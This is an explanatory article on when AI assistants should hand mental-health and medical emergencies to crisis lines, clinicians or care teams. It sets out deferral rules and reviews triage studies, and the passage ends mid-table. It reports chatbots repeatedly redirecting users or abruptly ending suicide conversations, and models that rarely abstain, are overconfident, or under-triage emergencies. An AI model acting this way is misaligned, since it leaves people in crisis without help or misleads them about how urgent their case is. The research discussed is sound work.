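# When AI assistants should hand decisions to care teams, crisis lines and on-call clinicians

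## The people and services an assistant can hand a case to

Many people bring worries about their health to AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. In the United States, nearly one in five adolescents and young adults report using a chatbot for mental health advice or support, according to *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk* (Zuromski, Meagher and colleagues, 2026), a review by researchers at the text-based crisis service Crisis Text Line. Some of these conversations are emergencies, which usually need a person. Medical staff routinely use handoffs to pass a case, and responsibility for the next decision, from one person or team to another. For example, ambulance crews hand over to emergency departments, and night nurses hand over to day nurses. A handoff from an AI assistant may fail immediately because often no particular person is waiting to receive the case.

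Suppose a man writes to an assistant at 3 a.m. that he has thought about killing himself all week and that tonight he has worked out how. The assistant can reply within seconds, ask whether he is alone and safe right now, and keep talking for as long as he likes. It can explain what happens when someone calls a crisis line. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes training ChatGPT to calm the situation, refuse harmful details, and guide the user toward support in such cases.

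A clinician who heard the same words would also do some of this. Zuromski and colleagues list the usual recommendations for young people who disclose suicidal thoughts: assessing how severe and imminent the risk is, connecting those at high risk to emergency services, giving crisis resources, and encouraging contact with a parent or another trusted adult. The clinician may also work through a safety plan listing the person's warning signs, ways of coping, people to turn to, and steps to keep lethal means out of reach.

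An assistant can hold the conversation that most of these steps require, but it cannot examine the man, prescribe medication, admit him to a ward or visit him at home. It also cannot tell that he is drunk if he does not mention it, or follow up with any authority. A clinic can ring a patient who misses an appointment, change his medication or ask a colleague to visit. If the man closes the app at ten past three, the assistant can usually do nothing more.

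### Who answers and who decides

A crisis line is a phone, text or chat service for people in acute distress. The main one in the United States is the 988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline, a single national number that connects people to more than 200 local centres, with backup centres for calls that the local one does not pick up. The counsellor may be an employee or a trained volunteer, and is often not a licensed clinician. Counsellors listen, ask directly about suicide, and try to agree with the caller on how to get through the next hours. The caller makes almost all the decisions, but a counsellor who believes that the caller is about to die can ask for active rescue, which means sending emergency services without the caller's agreement. The centre is responsible for how its staff handle the contact. Its involvement mostly ends with the contact, although some centres call back.

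Nurse triage lines assess how urgent a symptom is. Someone with chest pain at night wants to know whether to call an ambulance, drive to a hospital or wait until morning. Following a written protocol that senior clinicians have approved, the nurse asks about breathing, sweating and past heart trouble, then judges how urgent the case is. The caller decides whether to follow the advice. In some services, including England's NHS 111, trained call handlers with decision software answer calls before nurses do. NHS 111 callers can also choose a mental health option that connects them to local crisis staff.

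Hospitals and clinics use an on-call rota to cover the hours when most of their staff are at home. The rota is a schedule that names who must respond to urgent requests during a set period, and that person is the on-call clinician. On many rotas this is a fairly junior doctor who can escalate difficult cases to a senior one. Escalation means handing a case to someone with more authority or skill because it has crossed a set threshold. The rota matters for responsibility as much as for speed, because nobody is responsible for a message sent to "the clinic" at 3 a.m. If the message goes to the on-call clinician, one identifiable person is responsible for it until they deal with it or pass it on.

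A care team looks after a known group of patients over months or years. It may include nurses, physician assistants, a pharmacist and a social worker, who each make decisions within the limits of their own licence. A supervising physician makes the decisions beyond those limits and is responsible for any work they delegate. If the man at 3 a.m. has such a team, its members are probably asleep, but the team is in many ways the best place for his case to end up because they know his history and can see him again next week.

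Emergency services are the only ones on this list that routinely go to the person. A dispatcher decides what to send, the crew decides what to do on arrival, and at the hospital a physician, often with a psychiatrist, decides whether to admit the person. Police officers and certain clinicians can hold someone briefly against their will where the law allows it and the danger is serious enough. An assistant has no such power, and a crisis counsellor can only ask others to use it. Emergency crews also need an address, which the assistant may not have.

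### With and without clinical staff

Which of these services an assistant can reach depends mostly on who runs it.

A general-purpose assistant belongs to a technology company and serves anyone who opens it. The company has no medical record for the user, has no appointment to offer, and may not know the user's real name or location. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes a network of nearly 300 physicians and psychologists, more than 170 of whom had helped with the company's recent mental health research. They wrote model answers, rated the safety of responses and gave guidance. That work may well improve what the man reads at 3 a.m., but it does not put a doctor on duty to take his case.

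OpenAI can also change which software answers a user. In September 2025 it said that it was beginning to route some conversations, such as those with signs of acute distress, to its slower "reasoning" models, according to Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025). It has since added "safety summaries", short notes that carry relevant warning signs into later conversations for a limited time, as it explained in May 2026. Both measures address the problem that a worrying request can look harmless by itself. Neither is a handoff, because the next decision still rests with the software and the user.

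An assistant inside a health service is in a different position because its users are signed-in patients of a hospital, clinic or telehealth company. The service holds their diagnoses, prescriptions, addresses and next-of-kin details, and it already owes them care. Most importantly, it has staff, so when a patient's answers cross a threshold, the assistant can page the on-call clinician, who can open the record and phone the patient. However, this arrangement helps only people who are already patients somewhere, and only during the hours when a clinician is on call.

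Researchers tend to study the two settings separately. Zuromski and colleagues, for instance, review only general-purpose chatbots and companion products designed for emotional connection. They exclude purpose-built mental health apps because their makers had explicit clinical intent and different regulatory considerations apply. For handoffs, though, the product category is a poor guide, since the same underlying model can run in a consumer app and in a hospital portal. If a clinic's website assistant does not know who is typing and nobody monitors it after six in the evening, it is for practical purposes a general-purpose assistant. The handoff depends mostly on whether the system can identify the patient and whether a clinician is on duty to respond.

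### Forms of handoff, from weakest to strongest

The forms below run roughly in order of how much of the next decision a human other than the user takes on.

Referral means telling someone where to get help and leaving them to make contact. For the man at 3 a.m., the assistant sends a message containing the number 988. This barely meets the strict definition of a handoff, since no other person has accepted the case or even heard of it. Zuromski and colleagues similarly regard a phone number as a bare minimum that shifts responsibility for the next step from the chatbot to the user. Some platforms now let users start contact with a hotline from within the chat. The man would not have to dial, but he would still have to choose to press the button, and if the line were busy he would still have no one to talk to.

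In a warm handoff, the first helper connects the person directly to the next one and stays until the connection is made. A receptionist does this by walking a distressed patient to the duty nurse. Zuromski and colleagues propose studying a chatbot version, in which the assistant would connect the person to a human crisis counsellor in real time. The handoff is not complete until the counsellor replies. Zuromski and colleagues note that such a system would first need answers to some practical questions, including how a transfer begins and what happens when no counsellor is free. Another question is whether the counsellor can read the conversation so far or the person has to start again.

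A third-party alert is a message from an assistant's provider to someone other than the user, such as a relative or the police. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes ChatGPT's optional version for adults, which notifies a person the user chose in advance. Alerts rank above the warm handoff here because they don't depend on the user picking up a phone at his worst moment. That ranking is debatable, because a counsellor on the line is trained and awake, while a brother who gets a text at 3 a.m. may be neither and has no professional duty to act. An alert to the police is a much stronger intervention and can lead to active rescue.

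The remaining two forms require employed clinicians, so in practice they belong to health services. Under live supervision, a clinician watches the AI conversation as it happens and can stop it or take over. The clinician is responsible from the first message, and a handoff mid-conversation takes seconds because the clinician has already read the case. This requires one clinician for each conversation, or for as many conversations as one clinician can safely watch at once.

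Under asynchronous sign-off, a clinician reviews the AI's notes and proposed advice after the conversation, before the patient receives the advice. This form of oversight gives the clinician the most authority, because no advice goes out on the software's judgement alone. Under live supervision, what the assistant tells the patient stands unless the clinician steps in.

But the stronger options are not always faster. Asynchronous sign-off suits a rash or a repeat prescription. It would be nearly useless to a suicidal man if the reviewer doesn't open the queue until eight in the morning, so a service that relies on it needs a separate, faster route for emergencies. A plain referral is the weakest of the five, but he would see it while he is still using the assistant.

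### How many people this concerns

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent. It also estimated that 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. About 0.07% of weekly users showed possible signs of an emergency involving psychosis or mania. The groups overlap, so the percentages cannot be added to get a total.

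That month OpenAI (2025) put ChatGPT's audience at more than 800 million weekly users, and 0.15% of 800 million is 1.2 million people a week. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), published in February, reported more than 900 million weekly users, and by December the count was about 1.2 billion, according to Faisal (2026), in *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide*. At the same share, that would be 1.8 million people a week. It is unclear whether the share has stayed the same, because OpenAI's safety posts of February and May 2026 contain no new estimate, and both the models and the mix of users have changed since the original one.

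The 1.8 million figure is also rough because one person with several accounts or devices can be counted as more than one weekly user. OpenAI's own research acknowledges this problem, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users* (2026).

The share is also hard to measure, as OpenAI warned when it published the estimate, because a detector for something this rare has to tolerate false alarms to catch a useful portion of the real cases. Among a million users, 0.15% is 1,500 people. Suppose a detector finds 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. It would produce 1,350 correct flags and nearly 10,000 false ones. OpenAI has not published the error rates behind its 0.15%, so the true share could be lower. It could also be higher, because the estimate covers only explicit indicators and people often hint instead.

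The figures also don't measure how many of these users need a handoff. Some will already have a therapist, some will be describing a plan they have since abandoned, and some will be in the same position as the man at 3 a.m. The estimates leave out physical emergencies, such as the chest pains, overdoses and fevers in infants that people describe to the same assistants.

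## A rule for deciding when to hand over and when to answer

An assistant that can pass cases to people needs a deferral rule, which sets the cases it should answer and the cases it should leave to a human. Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, derived the best such rule for pattern recognition systems, such as machines that read handwriting. Chow let the machine decline to classify an item, which researchers now call the reject option. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* summarises the result as a rule that the machine should decline whenever its expected loss from answering exceeds the fixed loss from declining. If a misread postcode costs a post office a pound and having a clerk read it costs ten pence, the machine should answer only when its reading is at least 90% likely to be correct.

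A fixed penalty for handing over makes sense if the clerk reads every postcode equally well. Doctors are better at some cases than at others, so Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, replaced the fixed penalty with the human's expected error on the case at hand, and called this learning to defer. Their example is a model that looks for melanoma and is often wrong about tumours without pigment. Under the reject option, it would pass those tumours to a doctor. But if the doctor is even worse at spotting them, the patient is better off with the model's uncertain answer. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, proved that when every mistake counts the same, the model should defer if the expert is at least as likely to be right. Their framework can also include a penalty for using the expert's time, and it allows for an expert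 who has information the model doesn't have.

Google DeepMind (2023) applied the idea to medical images with a tool called CoDoC. CoDoC takes the confidence score of a separate AI that reads the scans and learns, from past cases with a known diagnosis, at which scores that AI was more reliable than the clinicians. On mammograms from a UK screening programme, it cut false positives by 25% without missing more cancers, and cut clinicians' workload by 66%, compared with the usual practice of two readers per scan. DeepMind called the setting hypothetical. The setting also had three advantages that are missing when someone is suicidal at 3 a.m.: a radiologist is always available, a day's delay does little harm, and there are thousands of old cases to learn from.

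Language models have deferral thresholds even when nobody has set one. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, gave eight models everyday prediction tasks, such as whether a hotel guest would cancel. They told each model how accurate such predictions tend to be, then asked it to act on its prediction or escalate to a person. The best threshold depends only on how bad a wrong action is relative to asking someone. If a wrong action is four times as bad, the model should act only when it is more than 75% likely to be right. GPT-5-mini was as likely to act as to escalate at an accuracy of 53%, while GPT-5-nano reached that point at 91%. Two other models escalated so often that their estimated thresholds were above 100%. Neither size nor model family predicted a model's threshold.

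Stating the four-to-one ratio and allowing more reasoning raised GPT-5-mini's share of correct choices from 65% to 87%. None of the tasks was medical, and stronger models released since may behave differently. Still, if a company doesn't choose a threshold for its assistant, training will set one by accident.

### When the human is busy

Much of the 2026 work on deferral concerns how many people are available to take cases. *Operating Imperfect AI* (Wang and Rachev, 2026) argues that a fixed price per question suits crowd workers but not a hospital department, where every extra case delays all the others. Each escalation delays more cases as the backlog grows, so the best policy escalates fewer cases when the queue is long. When the AI becomes less reliable, the best policy escalates more, even though the experts may be overwhelmed at that point. Wang and Rachev prove that beyond a certain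 load, no policy can keep the system safe without the queue growing forever.

Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, worked out when a language model answering exam questions, some of them medical, should defer to experts. The penalty was 1 unit for a wrong answer, 0.25 for a review, and 0.03 per round for each waiting question. The experts cleared a question in about a third of the rounds. With those penalties, the best policy never defers a question that the model has more than a 69% chance of getting right, even when the queue is empty. As the queue fills, that threshold falls.

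Handing over fewer cases when the queue is long is sensible for exam questions, which are all equally urgent. A clinic that applied this rule without changes might keep a suicidal patient with the software because twenty people with rashes were waiting. It would do better to let urgent cases jump the queue and limit handovers only for the rest.

The human's error rate can change too. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) models human performance that varies with workload, and in *Learning When to Automate* (2026) the system must learn how skilled the chatbot and the human agents are as it operates. But Saketos and colleagues assume that experts are always right and eventually answer every question sent to them. In a crisis referral, the person contacted may be wrong or may never respond.

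### Adding the chance that nobody answers

To cover real handoffs, the rule needs a few more quantities:

- *A* is the expected harm if the assistant answers alone.
- *H* is the expected harm if a human takes the case.
- *W* is the harm of waiting for that human.
- *q* is the connection rate, the share of people referred or transferred who actually reach a human helper.
- *N* is the harm if the assistant refers the person and they reach nobody.
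- *C* is the cost of the human's time, including the delay to other people in the queue.

The assistant should hand over when

*q*(*H* + *W*) + (1 − *q*)*N* + *C* < *A*

The left side is the expected harm of trying to hand over. The person gets through with probability *q*, after a wait, and otherwise ends up with *N*. If everyone gets through at once (*q* = 1 and *W* = 0), the rule reduces to learning to defer with a penalty for using the expert's time.

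All the terms except *q* have to be on the same scale, which is difficult. In content moderation, *LLM Performance Predictors* (2026) uses dollars, pricing a review at the moderator's hourly rate and a mistake at the business lost when customers leave. But there is no agreed price for a missed heart attack or a suicide.

*N* is the least familiar term, and there is some evidence that it can exceed *A*. Siddals, Torous and Coxon (2024), in *It happened to be the perfect thing*, interviewed 19 people who used chatbots for their mental health. Most had received scripted warnings or redirections to professionals, and for some this felt like rejection when they needed help. One woman told a chatbot that she had already called her local crisis line and it hadn't helped, but the chatbot kept sending her back to professionals. *The Application and Ethical Implication of Generative AI in Mental Health*,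 a systematic review, describes chatbots that abruptly ended conversations about suicide and left users feeling abandoned. These reports of feelings come from small samples and don't establish how much harm followed. *N* could even be lower than *A* for someone who responds to being turned away by calling a friend.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that *A* = 10, *H* = 4, *W* = 1, *C* = 1 and *N* = 14. In this example, a human would do much better than the assistant, but a failed referral would leave the person worse off than no referral. The left side is then 5*q* + 14(1 − *q*) + 1, or 15 − 9*q*, which is less than 10 when *q* is above 5/9. If fewer than about 56% of people get through, the assistant does less harm by answering alone.

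If the assistant instead keeps helping until someone picks up, a person who never gets through gets the same help as if the assistant had never tried to hand over, so *N* falls to 10, the same as *A*. The left side becomes 11 − 5*q*, and the break-even connection rate drops to 0.20. The table adds a more capable assistant, with *A* = 7, and leaves *H*, *W* and *C* unchanged.

| Invented case | *A* | *N* | Break-even connection rate |
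|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant refers and stops | 10 | 14 | 0.56 |
| Assistant stays until someone answers | 10 | 10 | 0.20 |
| More capable assistant refers and stops | 7 | 14 | 0.89 |
| More capable assistant stays until someone answers | 7 | 7 | 0.50 |

If the assistant stays with the user, the only loss from a failed attempt is *C*, the human's time. Even that may be an overestimate, since the rule counts *C* whether or not anyone picks up. If it counted *C* only for completed connections, an assistant that stayed should attempt the handoff at any connection rate above zero, as long as *H* + *W* + *C* is less than *A*. Keeping the user company during the wait may also reduce *W*.

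When a crisis line has a long queue, callers wait longer (*W* rises), more of them hang up before anyone answers (*q* falls), and each new caller delays the others (*C* rises). A threshold set for a quiet period can therefore be badly wrong on a busy night.

### Should an assistant route by default?

People who want assistants to route emergencies to humans by default can point to what an assistant cannot do in a conversation. A woman with chest pain needs an ECG and a blood test. A nurse on the phone can hear that a caller is slurring his words, and a crisis counsellor can get an ambulance sent. Under the rule, *A* is high and *H* is low in these cases, because much of the harm comes from facts that only an examination would reveal or steps that only a person can take.

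Their other argument is accountability. *The Application and Ethical Implication of Generative AI in Mental Health* warns that users may credit an AI with clinical authority although it has no professional accountability. A doctor, by contrast, can lose their licence for sending home a patient with an obvious heart attack. The rule has no separate term for accountability, but if it makes clinicians more careful, it should appear as a lower *H*. A scoping review, *Safety Mechanisms and Risk Mitigation in Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots*, calls review by clinicians or trained staff an ideal approach to managing crises. These arguments are convincing for a hospital's own assistant with a clinician on call, where *q* may be close to 1, but much less so for a consumer app that displays a phone number, because they assume that someone answers.

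Others think that an assistant should answer fully and hand over only when it sees signs of danger. Their argument starts with people who have little other support. In *Exploring Real-World Use of AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support*, most participants ranked constant availability and accessibility as their top reasons for using chatbots. Someone on a six-month waiting list often has no realistic alternative to the assistant, so *q* is low and *W* is high.

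They also dispute *H*. Clinicians get tired and make mistakes, and in simulated text consultations Google's research system AMIE diagnosed more accurately than primary care doctors. *Automated Safety Testing and Reporting Application for Conversational Safety Monitoring* cites early randomised trials in which AI therapy chatbots reduced symptoms, though therapy trials don't test how chatbots handle emergencies. As assistants improve, *A* falls. With the invented numbers, once *A* falls to 6 there is no reason to hand over even if a human always answers, because *H*, *W* and *C* add up to 6.

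The argument from rising ability has a limit, because a better model lowers the part of *A* that comes from bad judgement but not the part that comes from being unable to act. An assistant that correctly identifies a heart attack still cannot treat it, so for physical emergencies *A* may stay high however much models improve. Advocates of answering fully mostly accept this, which is why they keep an exception for danger signs, but their approach then depends on the assistant noticing those signs.

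A third approach is to answer the user and connect them with human help at the same time. *Seeking Late Night Life Lines* (Ajmani, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) provides the best support for this approach. It draws on written accounts from 53 US adults who had turned to an AI in a mental health crisis, and on interviews with 16 mental health experts. The users had often turned to the AI because they could not reach a professional or were afraid of burdening other people. The experts considered human connection essential. Ajmani and colleagues conclude that an assistant should act as a bridge, calming any intention to do harm while making the user readier to take a positive step, such as calling someone. They also note that few people use a hotline when a website shows it without context.

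This approach affects both *q* and *N*. A person who fears being a burden may not dial a number on a screen, but might after ten minutes of talking about what the call would be like. One man Siddals and colleagues interviewed said that using a chatbot had made him more comfortable about seeing a therapist. Both studies rely on volunteers, and Ajmani and colleagues recruited theirs through a mental health charity, so both studies probably missed many of the people for whom the AI did nothing or made things worse.

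The main objection to having the assistant stay is that its good company could make the user less likely to call. Suppose that 60% of people get through when the assistant refers them and stops. With the invented numbers, the expected harm is 9.6. If the assistant stays and 60% still get through, the harm falls to 8. But if staying halves that rate to 30%, the harm is 9.5, which removes nearly all of the benefit. None of these studies measured whether staying makes people more or less likely to call.

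Answering and connecting still seems the best default for emergencies, mainly because it requires the least knowledge. An assistant that refers and stops needs to know whether tonight's connection rate is above or below 56%, while one that answers and connects only needs the rate to be above 20%. But the order of steps matters. Someone with crushing chest pain should call an ambulance first and talk to the assistant while waiting, because *W* grows by the minute.

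### Estimating harm for one person

The rule treats *A* and *H* as known, but for an individual they are mostly guesses, and the answer is sensitive to them. If *A* in the example could be anywhere from 8 to 12, the break-even connection rate ranges from 0.78 down to 0.33 for an assistant that refers and stops, but only from 0.33 down to 0.14 for one that stays. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that even Chow's simple rule is no longer optimal when the probability estimates contain errors.

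A model's own confidence is an uncertain guide to when it should hand over. Saketos and colleagues had models answer each question 20 times and used the level of agreement as a confidence score. On medical exam questions, the score was almost useless. When all 20 answers agreed, the larger model was right only 79% of the time and the smaller one 68%. Both were much smaller than the models behind popular assistants. But Testoni and Calixto (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, found that the reliability of a model's uncertainty depends on the clinical specialty and the type of question, so results from cardiology may not apply to psychiatry. Confidence can be more useful in narrow tasks. In *Teaching LLMs to Recommend and Defer in Underrepresented Epilepsy Care* (2026), a stricter confidence threshold made treatment recommendations more accurate, but the model gave them for fewer patients.

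Models also tend to answer when they should abstain. Cocchieri, Ragazzi and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs (Almost) Never Abstain Under Medical Uncertainty*, removed the correct answer from medical multiple-choice questions and added the option "I abstain". Models rarely chose it, even when the researchers hid the question. *CLEAR* (2026) reports that the wording of the option affects how often models abstain, and that they abstain least when it is phrased as asking for help. When the only choices were a wrong answer and a request for help, models requested help 36% of the time, less than the 50% expected from choosing at random.

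It would be unwise to rely on an assistant to volunteer that a case is beyond it. In *Knowing When to Abstain*, Machcha, Yerra and colleagues (2026) found that giving models an explicit option to abstain helped far more than making them larger, which is a reason to build the handoff in as a visible choice. The study used exam questions with no right answer, so its results may not fully apply to conversations with frightened patients.

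An assistant can also ask a question to try to improve its estimate before deciding. In *Decide, Ask, or Defer*, Yang and Wu (2026) gave three recent models 200 partial descriptions of synthetic patients and let them diagnose, ask for one more fact or defer to a clinician. The models' choices differed in 137 of the 200 cases. Yang and Wu also compared how one model, Qwen, did with these three options and with only two, diagnosing or abstaining. With three options, 14 of the 32 wrong diagnoses it had made with two became correct diagnoses or deferrals. But it also lost 43 of its 105 correct diagnoses, most likely because it now asked or deferred where it had been right to answer. Even when Qwen had all the evidence, it still asked for more half the time.

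Yang and Wu could not say which deferrals were right, because their data record the diagnosis but not whether a clinician should have taken the case. Real services have a similar problem. Saketos and colleagues point out that a system trained on expert reviews learns only about the cases it sent for review. If overconfidence leads it to stop deferring a type of case, it no longer gets the reviews that would reveal its mistakes. Consumer assistants get even less feedback. If the man at 3 a.m. closes the app, the company usually learns nothing about what happened to him, whether or not the assistant gave him a number to call.

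With suicide, the probabilities are also small and hard to tell apart. Someone with a one-in-a-hundred chance of dying might write nearly the same message as someone with a one-in-a-thousand chance, even though the first risk is ten times as bad and *A* should differ accordingly. *Safety Mechanisms and Risk Mitigation in Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots* found no consensus standard for identifying a crisis. A company can realistically set *A* and *H* for groups of cases, such as "states a plan and has the means", and accept that it will be wrong about many people within each group.

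### The user's right to decide

The rule also leaves out what the person wants. An adult who understands the risk can refuse to see a doctor, even if seeing one would clearly reduce the expected harm. Someone may refuse a crisis line because a previous call ended with police at the door. A careful estimate should count that fear as part of *H*. But a right to refuse is more than a harm to be weighed, because otherwise even a small net reduction in expected harm would justify overriding it.

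It would be better to use the rule to decide what the assistant offers and how strongly it urges it, and to let the user decide whether to accept. Refusals then lower *q*. If 70% of users agree to a transfer and counsellors answer 80% of those transfers, the connection rate is 0.56, the break-even point for an assistant that refers and stops. Explaining the call honestly, including when a counsellor might send the police, could raise or lower the share who agree, but those who do would better understand what they were agreeing to.

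Overriding people also does harm that doesn't show up in any single case. One man told Siddals and colleagues that after a chatbot flagged his message, he began to avoid such topics. If users learn that certain words trigger a transfer they don't want, they will stop using those words, and the assistant will have less information the next time. The case for overriding a refusal is strongest when someone is about to die and may not be able to weigh the decision, which is roughly the threshold crisis lines already use for active rescue.

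## How well assistants recognise danger and direct people to help

An assistant can hand over an emergency only if it recognises it. It can err by judging a case less urgent than clinicians do (under-triage) or more urgent (over-triage). Researchers mostly measure these errors with vignettes, short written cases that clinicians have already sorted by urgency.

### Medical emergencies

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a health section within ChatGPT, on 7 January 2026. Two days later, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues began the test reported in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (2026). They wrote 30 scenarios from 21 fields of medicine, each in two versions: one with only symptoms and medical history, and one that added measurements such as blood tests. They tested each of the 60 versions under 16 combinations of conditions, varying the patient's race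 and gender, whether friends or family had played the symptoms down, and whether something made it hard for the patient to get care. This produced 960 responses.

Every prompt required one of four answers: stay at home, see a doctor in the next few weeks, see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, or go to the emergency department now. Three physicians set the correct answers using clinical guidelines. They accepted only one answer for half of the vignettes and two neighbouring answers for the other half, which were borderline cases.

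ChatGPT Health under-triaged 52% of the emergencies that had a single correct answer, each time by telling the patient to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. It over-triaged 65% of the patients who could safely have stayed at home. It did better on cases of intermediate urgency, getting 93% of the "next few weeks" cases and 77% of the "24 to 48 hours" cases right.

The 52% figure (33 of 64 responses) is less reliable than it looks because the responses all came from two scenarios: an asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood when the body lacks insulin. Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 misses. The asthma patient had used a rescue inhaler four times in 12 hours with only partial relief, and in one version a blood test showed carbon dioxide building up, a sign of failing breathing. ChatGPT Health often mentioned the warning signs but treated the patient's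 ability to speak in full sentences as reassuring.

After a reviewer objected to the small number of emergencies, Ramaswamy and colleagues added four textbook ones: stroke, severe allergic reaction, meningitis and a tear in the aorta. ChatGPT Health recommended the emergency department in all 128 responses to these cases. The researchers conclude that it recognises classic emergencies but fails when the danger depends on how an illness is likely to progress. Their results fit that conclusion, but two scenarios are too few to establish it.

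Reassurance from friends or family made a clear difference only in the borderline cases, where the share of answers that differed from the usual one rose from 3.3% to 13.3%. The paper reports an odds ratio of 11.7, meaning that the odds of a changed answer were nearly 12 times as high. This ratio is larger than the fourfold rise in the raw share because it comes from a statistical model that compares versions of the same vignette. Of the 40 changed answers, 21 became less urgent, and only 3 of all 480 borderline responses fell below the lowest level that the physicians accepted.

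ChatGPT Health can also show a "Help is available" banner that links to the 988 Lifeline. Ramaswamy and colleagues checked for it in seven scenarios about suicidal thoughts, and it appeared in 41 of 224 responses. For one patient who had thought of a method, the banner appeared all 16 times when his message contained only symptoms, but never when it also contained normal test results, which have no bearing on whether someone intends to kill himself. The banner appeared in 23 of 32 responses to a patient with no method in mind, but never in two other scenarios where the patient had a method in mind.

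A reply may still have recognised the danger when the banner was missing. ChatGPT Health under-triaged only 1 of the 64 psychiatric cases with one correct answer. But the banner is the part of the screen that a person in crisis can press, and whether it appeared had no sensible relation to risk.

### Replies and retests

Pulse Today reported that OpenAI welcomed independent research but said the study did not reflect how people typically use ChatGPT Health. The journal's reviewers had raised similar points. One noted that real users write long, disorganised messages, and that people in a true emergency are more likely to call an ambulance than to open an app. Ramaswamy and colleagues replied that tidy vignettes make the task easier, so errors in real use are probably at least as common. However, their prompt told ChatGPT Health to choose an answer even if it would normally ask a question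 first, which makes the task harder.

Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure in consumer health AI*, measured how much the wording of a case and the answer format affect triage results. They gave the same 60 vignettes to six models: GPT-5.3 Instant, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They used either the original wording or a rewrite in a patient's own words, and asked for either a letter or free text. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 also sorted the free-text answers into the four triage levels.

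| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Emergencies under-triaged |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Letter, with explanation and confidence | 17% |
| Original | Free text | 35% |
| Patient's own words | Free text | 50% |
| Patient's own words | Letter only | 21% |

The answers behind the 50% were mostly sensible, although the figure looks like a replication of the original result. For ketoacidosis without measurements, the models' typical advice was to check glucose and ketones now, get seen today, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or could not be taken. The scale has no level for "today", so the judges scored this as "24 to 48 hours". Across all 60 vignettes, 60% of the free-text answers made the next step depend on information the model did not yet have.

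ChatGPT Health's failure on the asthma vignette with measurements is harder to attribute to the prompt format. It sent the patient to the emergency department in only 3 of 16 responses, whereas all six models did so every time they answered the original prompt, which had the same format. Without the measurements, the six models under-triaged most of the time too, but a physician who checked the answers doubted that going to hospital immediately was the only defensible choice.

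ChatGPT Health probably had a real weakness in January 2026, but the study doesn't show that it misses half of all emergencies. Jia, Omar and colleagues (2026), in *OpenEvidence errs on the safe side in a structured test of triage recommendations*, ran the same test on OpenEvidence, a tool for doctors. OpenEvidence under-triaged 12.5% of the emergencies, and reassurance from friends or family had no measurable effect on it. It over-triaged 68% of the patients who could have stayed at home, slightly more than ChatGPT Health did.

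All of these tests supply the relevant facts in one message. *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM* describes a randomised study in which a model triaged accurately when it worked alone but much less accurately when members of the public described the case to it. Some people left out important details or misread the reply, and the model sometimes gave too much weight to a single term. Vignette scores are therefore closer to a model's best performance than to its usual performance.

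### Psychiatric emergencies

No test can detect a plan to die the way a blood test can confirm ketoacidosis. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues, 2026) examined how well 15 models judge urgency without such a test. The models came from eight companies, and most were released between March 2025 and March 2026. A language model wrote the 112 vignettes used in the study, and a psychiatrist checked them. They covered four levels of urgency, from routine care to immediate assessment.

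The models under-triaged 23 of 415 emergencies (5.5%), always by advising assessment within 24 to 48 hours. In many of these cases, the model's response described severe deterioration but cited a lack of active suicidal intent or violence. However, 97% of the wrong answers were too urgent. When someone needed an assessment within a week, the models got the level right only 20% of the time, and four models never did.

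Clinicians also found the middle levels difficult. Two clinicians rating the same vignette agreed 63% of the time on average, and less often on intermediate cases. Some of the models' "errors" are therefore cases on which reasonable clinicians differ. The models' confidence ratings did not help identify errors either, because they were high for 96% of answers, including all 23 missed emergencies.

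Newer models were not reliably better at recognising emergencies. Weilnhammer and colleagues compared an older and a newer version of each of four models. The share recognised rose in two, fell in one and stayed the same in the fourth.

The models would probably do worse in real use than the 5.5% suggests, because a typical message in this test was 564 words long and contained every fact needed to judge the case. Someone writing at 3 a.m. may send only ten words, and the study did not test whether a model would ask for the missing facts. Two members of the team also work for Microsoft, which makes its own health assistant.

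### From recognising a crisis to acting on it

*DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026) examined what models write to someone in a crisis. Clinicians and crisis counsellors wrote the user's side of 718 conversations, covering 23 kinds of situation, including planning a suicide, the aftermath of an attempt, psychosis and grief. The user sends one message in 299 of the conversations and three in nearly all the rest.

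Each conversation has its own list of criteria for the model's final reply. A language model drafted most of the lists, then the clinicians reworded 88.5% of the drafted criteria and added many of their own. The finished lists contain 6,901 criteria, each with a weight from 1 to 20. Three language models, all of them also among those tested, judge whether a reply meets each criterion, and the majority decides. The score for one reply is

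score = Σ *wᵢℓᵢ* / Σ *wᵢ*

where *wᵢ* is the weight of criterion *i*, and *ℓᵢ* is 1 if the reply meets it and 0 if it does not. Suppose a list had only two criteria: acknowledging the user's pain, with weight 12, and giving the 988 number, with weight 18. A kind reply without the number would score 12/30, or 40%. A model's overall score is the average over three attempts at all 718 conversations.

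The median model scored 71.4% and the best 88.4%. Example replies that the clinicians had written or edited scored 98.7%. The clinicians could see the criteria as they worked, so this figure shows that a reply can meet them, but not how well a counsellor would do under the same conditions as the models.

| Developer | Models tested, with scores in % |
|---|---|
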